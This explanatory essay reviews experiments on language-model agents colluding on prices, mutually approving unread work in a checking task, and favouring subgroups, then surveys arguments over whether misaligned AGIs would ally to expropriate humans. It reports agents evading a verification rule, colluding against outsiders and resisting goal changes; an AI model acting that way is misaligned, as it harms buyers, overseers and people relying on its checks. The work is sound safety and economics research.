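Researchers who study AI agents can choose every member of a group, write each one's instructions and run the same situation dozens of times. They can also rerun it with one member replaced, which nobody can do with a coalition government, or copy a market halfway through to see what would have happened if one seller had acted differently. Most of these experiments involve sellers who might collude, so the outsiders are again the buyers.

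### How the pricing experiments work

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. Each model was instructed to maximize its own firm's long-run profit. Every round, it received past prices and its own sales, wrote notes for its next turn and chose a price. The models could not talk to each other, and nothing in their instructions suggested cooperating.

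Researchers compare the results with two benchmarks. At the *competitive price*, no seller could earn more by changing its own price alone. The *monopoly price* gives the sellers the highest combined profit. In the market that most of these studies use, a unit costs the seller $1, the competitive price for two sellers is about $1.47 and the monopoly price is about $1.92. With 100 potential buyers, each seller earns about $22 a round at the competitive price and $34 at the monopoly price. If one seller then cuts its price from $1.92 to $1.60, it earns $41 and the other earns $17.

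Fish and colleagues ran this market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, using OpenAI's GPT-4. Prices ended above the competitive level with both. When the instructions included a warning against undermining profitability, the sellers earned close to a monopolist's profit. When the instructions included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more, prices were lower. The researchers then went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and replayed the next round. The agent set a higher price, so worry about price wars probably helped keep prices up.

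### Sellers that differ

Two copies of one model are about as alike as coalition members can be. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether prices stay high when sellers differ. They used a fairly small open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and ran each pairing ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds.

| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
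| Two short-sighted agents | $1.47 | 0% |
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% |
| Only one sees its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller | $1.78 | 21% |

A short-sighted agent is instructed to care only about the current round, so it has no reason to pass up $41 for $34, whatever its partner does next. In a typical mixed pair, the short-sighted agent settled at about $1.60 and the patient one at about $1.65.

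Unequal data lowered prices in a different way. In a typical run, the agent without access to its rival's past prices could not tell whether the rival was cooperating, so it cautiously stayed at $1.60. The better-informed agent tried a higher price, got no response and ended up undercutting its rival at $1.55.

Pairing a larger model with a smaller one hardly changed the price, although the pair took more than twice as long to settle. The larger model held its price fairly steady, and the smaller one learned to follow it. Pairing a language model with a much simpler program, which learns by trial and error which prices are profitable, lowered prices more. Prices in those markets never settled and ended only 2% to 8% above the competitive level.

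Some evidence of this kind comes from real markets. Keppo and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which profit margins rose when both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

These differences may protect buyers less when the sellers use other models. When Keppo and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, two patient agents charged 57% above the competitive price. The markup fell to 36% when the agents had unequal patience and to 42% when they had unequal data. Prices were still $2.00 or more in both cases, above what a monopolist would charge, so the differences would have helped buyers little. These numbers are rough because each pairing was run only five times.

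### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues also varied the number of patient agents. Three agents charged 36% above $1.47, four charged 11% above and five charged 3% above. These percentages understate the markups over competitive prices, because $1.47 is the competitive price for two sellers and competition among more sellers would push prices lower. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) gives a competitive price of $1.33 for four sellers in the same market. The same demand formula gives about $1.37 for three and $1.31 for five.

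| Patient agents | Average price | Above $1.47 | Above the competitive price for that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | 15% |

On this measure, four agents overcharged buyers about as much as two did. The figure for five is, if anything, too low, because their prices never settled and Keppo and colleagues reported the lowest price in the final round. The three agents' average of $2.00 is exactly the monopoly price for three sellers in this market, but it is also a round number, so strategy may explain less of the match than it seems to.

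Lee's own experiment mixed the cheapest versions of Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek. Four sellers set prices for 200 rounds, and Lee ran each combination of models 20 times. Lee measured how much of the extra profit from monopoly pricing the sellers captured. Four Claude agents captured 79% of it, four Gemini agents 72% and four DeepSeek agents 24%. Four GPT agents captured none, because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying.

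Sellers captured an average of 31% in the mixed markets and 40% in the uniform ones, a gap that could easily be chance. If differences among sellers protected buyers, the mixed markets should have been clearly more competitive. Two Claude agents and two Gemini agents together captured 92%, more than agents of either model did in a uniform market. Only the market with one agent of each kind, where sellers captured 2%, was significantly less collusive than the average uniform market, but that difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons Lee made.

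Which models were in the market mattered more. Gemini opened at the highest price and tended to keep the others' prices up, but it earned the least of the three models that colluded because its partners charged slightly less and took its customers. Other oil exporters gained in a similar way when Saudi Arabia held back its own sales. GPT mainly made markets unstable. Hardly any market with two GPT agents settled on a price, though buyers still paid high prices in some of them.

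### High prices without an agreement

In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, every seller opened at $3.00 and kept that price. Each earned less than half of what it would have earned by competing. A cartel trying to raise its profits would not choose that price, so the sellers seem to have matched because they stuck with their first number, not because they colluded.

A high price can thus come from a mistake or a fixed habit. Economists say sellers collude when each keeps its price high because the others would punish a cut. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for this. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for a single round, and compared its rival's next moves in the two versions. Even a seller that cares only about current profit would match roughly a third of a 10% cut. An agent counted as punishing if it reacted more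 strongly than that and the cut was unprofitable for the seller that made it.

Tran and Yu prompted nine language models to set prices. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 punished a rival's price cut, which it matched in full, and it still reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Several of the other models wrote about price wars in their notes but never started one.

Tran and Yu also trained some small models against a rival that copied their last price and others against a rival that kept undercutting them. When paired with their own copies, both kinds of model could settle at about twice the cost of production and earn roughly one and a half times the competitive profit, so an observer could not have distinguished these markets by prices and profits alone. The models trained against the copycat ignored a 10% price cut, so a seller would have gained by making one. Those trained against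 the undercutter matched the cut, and in four of nine training runs this made it unprofitable.

Buyers pay the same price whether or not the sellers have an agreement, so the harm to them is the same, but the remedy differs. If nobody is enforcing the high price, a single seller that experiments with discounts will find them profitable, and the price may fall without intervention. If the other sellers would respond to every discount, somebody has to change the sellers' incentives. The test uses brief price cuts, so it could miss a seller that punishes only persistent ones, and Tran and Yu did not test the most advanced models from companies other than OpenAI.

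When agents can talk, they may agree openly. The forum post *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* describes an auction experiment in which selling agents had profit as their only goal and could use a chat channel. Models from every major developer repeatedly used the channel to agree on minimum prices. One seller proposed that they all ask for 63 in the next round, with "no undercutting". This resembles what OPEC's ministers did at Bali much more than silent price-matching does, although no seller needed the others' permission to sell for less.

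### Replacing a partner

Replacing one member of a coalition may help once its members are used to acting at an outsider's expense. Cahyono (2026) studied this in *Sticky Collusion*, using a task other than pricing because a pricing trial gave no usable test.

In Cahyono's experiment, two agents check each other's work. The rules allow an agent to approve the work only after reading the other's complete log, but the logs are too long to send, so an agent that follows the rules always rejects. Agents earn reward for verdicts that turn out to be correct, and approving usually earns more than rejecting. The harm from approving unread work falls on whoever relies on the checks. Pairs of agents often learned to approve each other's work unread. Cahyono saved the histories of 45 such pairs, 15 for each of three models, and tested changes on them.

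Most of the agents kept approving breaking the rule after they were told that the reward had stopped. Depending on the model, both agents still approved in 56%, 97% or 100% of later episodes. Cahyono then replaced one agent in each pair with a fresh one. With the reward switched off, the remaining agent still approved most of the time, but the newcomer never did. The pair broke the rule together only when both approved, so the newcomer's refusal worked much like a veto.

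While the reward remained in place, newcomers resisted only until they learned that objecting lost them points. Within five episodes, the agents had returned to their old habit in 43 of 60 runs with a newcomer of the same model and in 69 of 90 with a newcomer of a different one. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to protect outsiders by adding an independent member. However, waiving a rule that nobody could have met is a mild offence, and agents might resist longer if they could see a victim.

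Wiping both agents' memories ended the habit in all three models, and so did making it possible to send the complete logs. After the second change, the agents rejected nearly all the faulty work that Cahyono planted.

### Bringing prices down

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared three ways of lowering prices. The sellers were two copies of a DeepSeek model with the profit-minded instructions from Fish and colleagues' study. Without intervention, they set prices 57% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. A warning that somebody was monitoring the market reduced this to 24%. Deducting damages that grew as the sellers kept overcharging reduced it to 8%, although the agents saw only their lower profits and not the formula. Adding a third seller that picked prices at random around the competitive level for two sellers pushed the price below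 the competitive level for three.

Garra ran each version only seven times, and the effect of a warning clearly varies from model to model. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, two patient agents dropped their price to about $1.04, barely above cost. But firms have little reason to give their agents this instruction, and regulators would have trouble checking that they had.

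The third seller had no veto and did not aim to help buyers, but it helped them because it took no part in the other sellers' coordination. Standard Oil of California was similarly useful to Saudi Arabia because it stayed out of the Red Line Agreement.

### A subgroup within a team

The pricing experiments model buyers only as a formula. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) instead examined harm to other agents. The researchers gave teams a common task, such as scheduling meetings or moving patients between hospitals, and let a few members coordinate separately. The other members were outsiders to this subgroup because they had no say in its plans. The researchers then compared how close the subgroup and the others came to the best results available to them.

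Without instructions to favour itself, the subgroup gained an advantage over the rest of the team in 11 of the 19 models tested, which is barely more than half and could be chance. When told to maximize its own reward, it gained an advantage in 15 of the 19, and the team as a whole tended to do somewhat worse.

The subgroup's power also mattered. In the hospital task, a selfish subgroup that included the agent in charge of shared supplies usually did better than the rest of the team, while the team's total stayed about normal. Selfish subgroups without that agent were less successful and often lowered the team's total more. A team's total is therefore a poor guide to how its weaker members fared, because it can stay the same while a subgroup gains at the others' expense.

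### Different final goals and real vetoes

Almost every agent in these experiments has the goal of increasing profit or reward for itself or its group. The sellers differ in patience, data or ability. Patience comes closest to a difference in final goals, but a short-sighted seller still seeks profit, as its partner does, and gives more weight to early profit. As in the laboratory games with people, the researchers built the shared instrumental goal into the design.

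The sellers also have no formal veto. A seller that dislikes the high price can charge less, and may earn more by doing so. The pricing experiments, like the prisoner's dilemma with a bystander, therefore test whether sellers will keep a harmful bargain. They do not show whether members with different aims would refuse to make one.

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) comes closer to a direct test. A language model played three representatives, each told to get the best result for its own group. One requested a plan, another chose which plan to put to the vote, and all three voted. Under majority rule, GPT-4.1 agents played 12 games designed to create conflict, each under two conditions, and passed 15 of 24 offers, all 15 at some group's expense. Under unanimity, they passed only two offers, both of which benefited everyone.

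Ali played a further 60 games with Qwen, a Chinese model, again under two conditions. The representatives approved all 37 offers that helped every group. On each of the 83 offers that would have made a group lose points, that group's representative voted no. This is clear evidence that vetoes protect the agents who hold them. But every group that could lose had a vote, and even defenders of the objection expect unanimity to work in that situation.

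No published experiment seems to have included a group that has no vote and can be harmed by the others. Ali's game could easily be extended to include one. Some plans would benefit one represented group at the expense of the other two, like Ana's pet project. Others would benefit all three at the expense of a fourth group without a representative, like the plan to raise revenue from outsiders. A third kind would give all three represented groups smaller gains and harm nobody. The representatives would have the same final goal in half the games and unrelated final goals in the rest, and they would decide by unanimity, by majority or through a single representative.

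If the moderation argument is right, the fourth group should lose least when the goals differ and everyone has a veto. If the objection is right, vetoes should stop the pet projects, but plans that exploit the fourth group should pass about as often as they do without vetoes.

The same representatives would need to play many rounds, because proposers may have to learn what passes. In Ali's games with Qwen, half of the available plans would have benefited everyone, but when proposers could not see how many groups each plan helped, they proposed one of these plans in only 6 of 60 games. Some games should also mix models from different companies, because copies of one model probably share an attitude to outsiders. Three copies that each have a veto might therefore protect the fourth group no better than one copy would.

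## Would AI systems with different goals leave people out?

If several AI systems become more capable than people, they could make agreements in which people have no say. Some hope that the systems' conflicting goals would lead them to restrain one another. Others predict that the systems would settle their differences by dividing up what people own. Nobody has seen such a coalition, so both sides argue from theory and history.

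### The case that people would lose out

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo compares AI systems with the European empires, which were constantly at war with one another but divided up much of the world fairly peacefully. He imagines a prophet in a Native American tribe who notices that the Europeans have laws to keep the peace among themselves. The prophet suggests that the tribe register as a nation, sign treaties and rely on the balance of power, but this advice proves disastrous. Kokotajlo expects people to make the same mistake with AI. The systems may have different designs, goals and owners, and people may even tell them to compete, but he thinks they will still reach a deal that cuts people out.

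In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (2023), Thane Ruthenis tries to explain how rivals can agree at outsiders' expense. "Misaligned AGIs" are systems at least as capable as people that want things people don't. Ruthenis is responding to people who would play such systems off against each other, for instance by having one supervise another. Ruthenis argues that the strong agree at the expense of the weak because they talk to each other more, and that they don't need to like each other to do so.

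In Ruthenis's example, two rival industrial nations reach the land of a pre-industrial tribe. A clever member of the tribe offers to guide one nation to the resources it wants and lead its rival into a trap, in return for protection. The offer is good, but the two nations meet each other far more often than either meets the guide, and they have other matters to negotiate, such as a trade treaty. The first nation hints at the guide's offer to gain an advantage in those talks. The rival works out the plan and makes a better offer, and the two nations agree to exploit the tribe together.

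The guide loses mainly because each nation has more to gain from the other than from the tribe. Slow communication is also a handicap, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. Siam took no part in the Anglo-French talks of 1896 either, yet both empires spared its heartland to serve as a buffer.

Ruthenis also describes a more formal bargain, in which the AI systems could build a successor whose values are a weighted sum of their own and hand it everything they control. This sum, like those in Harsanyi's theorem, would leave out anyone outside the coalition. People couldn't join without help, because in this scenario they still don't know how to specify their own values or check whether a machine has them. An AI system could teach them, but it would then have to share with one more party.

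Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider a society of many AIs in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think a single system may well come to dominate, or several may merge. But if there were many, they argue, two of them could agree not to touch each other's things without permission, and wouldn't need to add that most of the Earth belongs to people. An AI that robbed people wouldn't look like a thief to other AIs, just as a farmer who takes eggs from his hens doesn't look like a thief to his neighbours.

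Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect people to keep legal control for long either. They imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and let the mice make the big decisions by running over a board of options. Nobody could predict when or how the human residents would take over, but they very likely would.

### The fear of being next

The economist Robin Hanson (2009, *Prefer Law to Values*) thinks people could be safe among much more capable robots with quite different values. He compares this to retiring abroad. Retirees have little work to offer, so they want a country that will respect their property, and they needn't care much about what else the locals want. He expects people to live comfortably among such robots if the robots apply the same law to people as they do to each other.

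A day later, in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson explained why robots might keep to that law, quoting his 1994 essay. Short people could get together and kill all the tall people tonight, but they know that blond people might be next. One successful attack makes another easier to organize, so even the attackers have reason to fear it. A group with ties throughout society is also hard to attack, because it will hear about the plan early and can retaliate or suggest a different victim.

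Guive Assadi builds on this reasoning in *The case for AI property rights* (2026). He asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska, where property outside federal ownership is worth roughly $1 trillion. They could change the constitution to allow it, and they would win a war. His main answer is that owners everywhere would lose confidence that their own property was safe, and would work and invest less. He cites the Bolsheviks, who nationalized industry and requisitioned farm produce between 1918 and 1921 while the Russian economy collapsed, though a civil war was also under way.

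Assadi therefore wants AI systems to earn wages and own property under the same law as people, so that they too would have something to lose. In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, AXRP host Daniel Filan objected that people who no longer did anything useful would be an obvious exception to these property protections. Assadi replied that each generation of AI systems will also expect to become obsolete, and won't want a rule that lets the strong rob whoever has stopped being useful.

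Assadi added that even systems that would never become obsolete might fear a strike by weaker ones. Filan pointed out that the strongest systems could copy themselves to replace the strikers. Assadi thought that the strikers might destroy their own computers first, and that small, cheap models would probably still be the best choice for simple, repetitive work.

### Peace through trade

Assadi's argument doesn't depend on people doing any work, whereas Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, rely on people having something to sell. They would let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as companies can, but would not give them a right to copy themselves.

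Salib and Goldstein argue that without such rights, people and AI systems are in a prisoner's dilemma. In their example, each side gets 3,000 if both leave the other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. A contract not to attack wouldn't help, since a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it.

Courts could enforce small contracts, such as some computing time in exchange for a new vaccine. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 exchanges each side has gained just over 5,000, more than it could get by attacking.

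This calculation treats distant gains as equal to immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later gains would generally just require more exchanges, but that holds only if the discount is small. If each exchange counted for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3,000, and a surprise attack would still yield more. A high volume of trade would probably solve this, because the discount from one exchange to the next would be tiny. Distrust is harder to deal with because, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, a side that expects an attack should still attack.

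Trade and AI systems' fear of being left out next could each protect people, but under different conditions. Trade could protect people even from a single AI system, if the system needed their work or would lose a lot by fighting them. It would stop protecting them if they used energy that was worth more to the system than anything they could do for it. The fear of being next could still protect people after their work had lost its value, but only if there were several AI systems that were unsure of one another.

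Peace also wouldn't guarantee that people kept what they have. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each would expect 40% from fighting, so both could do better with the kind of peaceful division that Fearon describes. But suppose the AI side had a 95% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 5%. It would then expect about 90% from fighting, and people would have to let it have at least that much to avoid a war.

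### When would an AI system refuse to join?

A simple calculation shows how strong the fear of being next has to be. Suppose that an AI system would gain 10 by helping to take people's property, and would lose 200 if the other systems later excluded it in the same way. Let p be the amount by which joining raises the chance of that exclusion. The system should refuse when

200p > 10,

which means when p is above 5%.

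The threshold rises with the value of what the systems could take. If each system's share of people's property were worth 40 instead of 10, a system would refuse only if p exceeded 20%. The temptation may therefore be greatest early on, when people still own nearly everything, although the systems would also be weaker then. Economic disruption lowers the threshold. With a share worth 10, a system that expected to lose 4 in trade after the expropriation would refuse if p exceeded 3%.

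The calculation also assumes that a refusal stops the plan, which is guaranteed only if every system has a veto. Otherwise the rest may go ahead anyway, and the system that refused would give up its 10 and face much the same risk as before, or a greater one if the others now distrusted it. Every system might therefore join a plan that it would have vetoed if it could. This favours the moderation argument, because the fear of being next protects people much better when each member has a veto.

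The others could still compensate a member that expects to lose. Suppose nine out of ten systems put p at 1% and each expects to gain 8, while the tenth puts it at 10% and expects to lose 10. If each of the nine gave the tenth 1.2, the tenth would receive 10.8 and have no reason to object, and each of the nine would still gain 6.8.

### Where the systems draw the line

The size of p depends on why the systems think they are entitled to take people's property. If the reason is that the owners are human, no AI system belongs to that group, and p might be only 1%. If the reason is that the owners are no longer useful, any system that expects a better successor could be next, and p might be 20%. A system would expect to gain 8 in the first case and lose 30 in the second, even though the same people lose the same property in both.

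*Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains why a clear line between groups is dangerous. Normally, the risk of punishment by everybody else helps protect a minority from anyone who might plot against it. But when an obvious line divides society, plotters can expect support from their own side. Robbing the other side also looks more like a one-off if there is no equally obvious place to draw the next line. The essay therefore suggests that people would be safer among many kinds of robots and mixtures of robots and humans, and warns against having separate laws for each group. Hanson's *Chalmers Reply #2* similarly recommends making the difference between "them" and "us" less salient and using the same institutions for both.

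This advice may not help if AI systems can see the line for themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares think the systems may be able to inspect one another's minds. Each could then check that the others would rob people but never another AI, and p would be close to zero. Assadi is doubtful, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves. If several systems built a machine to enforce their agreement, one of them might also hide a flaw in it. Filan thought AI systems would at least be easier to examine than people, since developers could keep a record of their training data. He is probably right, but the inspection could still be unreliable, and a system with 200 at stake would need to be fairly sure of the others.

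People's treatment of animals shows that a clear line between members and outsiders can last for a very long time. In the AXRP interview, Filan asked why people who kill pigs aren't worried that AI systems will follow their example. Assadi answered that pigs don't respect anyone else's right to life, and that most people have never thought about being succeeded by AI. But farmers have killed pigs for thousands of years without other farmers fearing for their own lives, because nobody expects to be treated like a pig.

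### Partial allies and cheap mercy

A commenter on Ruthenis's essay thinks it ignores the most likely case, in which some of the AI systems partly share people's goals. These systems could form an alliance around human interests, which they would have in common. The other systems might ally in response, but they would have little in common to keep them allied. The commenter compares the two groups to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War. Ruthenis conceded that the essay hadn't answered the strongest version of the opposing argument.

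A partly aligned system might veto a plan for people's sake, as Cleo did in the earlier example. Suppose the expropriation would cost people 100, and w is again the weight that the system gives to their losses. It refuses when

200p + 100w > 10.

If p is 3% and w is 0.05, neither the system's fear for its own position nor its concern for people would be enough alone to make it refuse, but together they come to 11 and it refuses. Designers might therefore not need to make an AI system care very much about people, as long as it also has some reason to worry about its own position.

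The Allies are a mixed precedent, however. They defeated the Axis, but at Yalta in 1945 the American, British and Soviet leaders agreed on Poland's eastern border with no Poles present.

Richard Ngo hopes that AI systems would find people's wishes easy to honour. Assadi makes a similar point about survival, arguing that an AI system that wanted raw materials would lose almost nothing by leaving human bodies alone, because they contain very little of the matter that people control. Filan notes that people also need things outside their bodies to stay alive.

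If a system would lose little by sparing people, it needs only a little concern for them to do so. If it gave up 0.1 and saved people from losing 100, any w above 0.001 would be enough. But a system with no concern for people would still have no reason to give up the 0.1, and one that would give up 0.1 to keep people alive may not give up the whole 10 to leave them their property.

*Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022) uses cats to illustrate what this might be like. People give cats food, affection and often medical care, but they also cooperate to spay them, and the cats can't influence that decision. The author can't tell whether the optimists or the pessimists are closer to the truth, and thinks that checks and balances among AI systems would at best leave people in a precarious position.

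None of these replies rules out an agreement between members with different goals to exploit outsiders. A partly aligned member has a reason to veto the plan for people's sake, and so does a member that cares about people only a little, if sparing them takes few resources. A member that fears being exploited next has a selfish reason to veto it. Trade instead brings people closer to being members themselves, because they can turn down a contract and go to court if an AI system breaks one.

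### How well the history fits

The optimists' examples mostly involve people who already belong to the group that might rob them. Alaska has two senators. Retirees can vote, and most workers expect to retire one day. Assadi also cites a man who sells ice cream on the beach, whose property is safe from Amazon even though Amazon is far more sophisticated. But he is a citizen of a state that can make Amazon obey the law. If AI systems became stronger than any government, the law would protect people from them only if the systems enforced it against themselves.

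The pessimists' examples have the opposite problem. Hens can't make a contract, and most Native American tribes met the Europeans as foreigners under a different system of law. People today own nearly all the property and write the laws under which companies build AI systems. If people lose control, they may lose it gradually, while living under the same law as the systems.

Assadi notes that some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule and lost them only in 1948. In the interview, he said the Spanish made the Aztec royal family nobles because it made Mexico easier to run. If the Indian princes kept their lands for a similar reason, they are better evidence for Salib and Goldstein, because the conquerors had a use for them.

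The Cherokees are a difficult case for Assadi. They adopted modern farming and a government similar to the American one, and they had treaties with the United States. President Andrew Jackson's administration forced them off their land anyway. Assadi considers this irrational as well as unjust, because it gave other tribes good reason to distrust American promises and made later wars harder. But the removal doesn't seem to have made white settlers worry that they would be next, because the racial line between them and the Cherokees was clear. They went on buying land and investing in it.

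Taking people's property would also harm them just as much if it were irrational. Filan worried that each AI system might have a small chance, say 0.5%, of starting to do this, and that others would follow once one had broken the rule against it. With 200 independent systems, the chance that at least one would start is about 63%. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but thought the systems might police one another.

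The commenter who proposed the alliance of partly aligned systems also disputes Ruthenis's version of colonial history, arguing that colonizers mostly competed with one another and that how a tribe fared often depended on which of them it chose as an ally. Ruthenis asked how often the colonized ended up better off as a result. Siam's experience partly supports the commenter, while Banda's supports Ruthenis.

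Assadi concedes that Tasmania may be a case where the strong took everything and it paid them to do so. The island's people had been cut off from the rest of the world for about 12,000 years when the British began to settle there in the early 19th century. The colonists killed many of them in a short war and removed most of the survivors to a small island, where nearly all of them died. (Aboriginal Tasmanians today descend largely from women who lived with seal hunters.)

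Assadi attributes this to the huge gap in technology, the absence of a shared system of property and the lack of any Tasmanian authority to negotiate with. The last point is too strong, because the colonial agent George Augustus Robinson negotiated with the surviving groups in the early 1830s and persuaded them to leave, though negotiating didn't save them.

Filan suggested that the gap between people and AI systems would eventually be just as large. Assadi agreed, but expects that the two will by then have long shared a system of property. He thinks people are in more danger if a powerful and clearly separate society of AI systems appears suddenly, which is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares expect. He therefore disagrees with them less about Tasmania than about how quickly AI will develop. At the start of 2026, Assadi put the chance of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve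 their own software faster and faster, at only 5–10%.

### What researchers have observed

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases the two sides were people, and neither was vastly more capable than the other.

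The evidence about AI systems is less direct. Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which models resisted attempts to change their goals, which suggests that conflicts with people are possible but not that AI systems would ally against them. The pricing experiments don't show that systems with different goals would form such alliances either. Assadi's personal judgement, which is not an estimate from data, is that the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction or enslavement is 5–10% if AI systems have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

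Researchers could use today's models to test whether the fear of being next protects outsiders. They could give AI agents different goals and some property each, and let them vote every round on whether to confiscate a group of accounts and share the proceeds. The researchers would describe the same accounts as belonging to humans in half the games and as the least productive ones in the other half. If the agents spared the unproductive accounts but took the human ones, the fear of being next would restrain them but do little to protect people. If they spared both, Hanson and Assadi would have better evidence than their historical examples provide.
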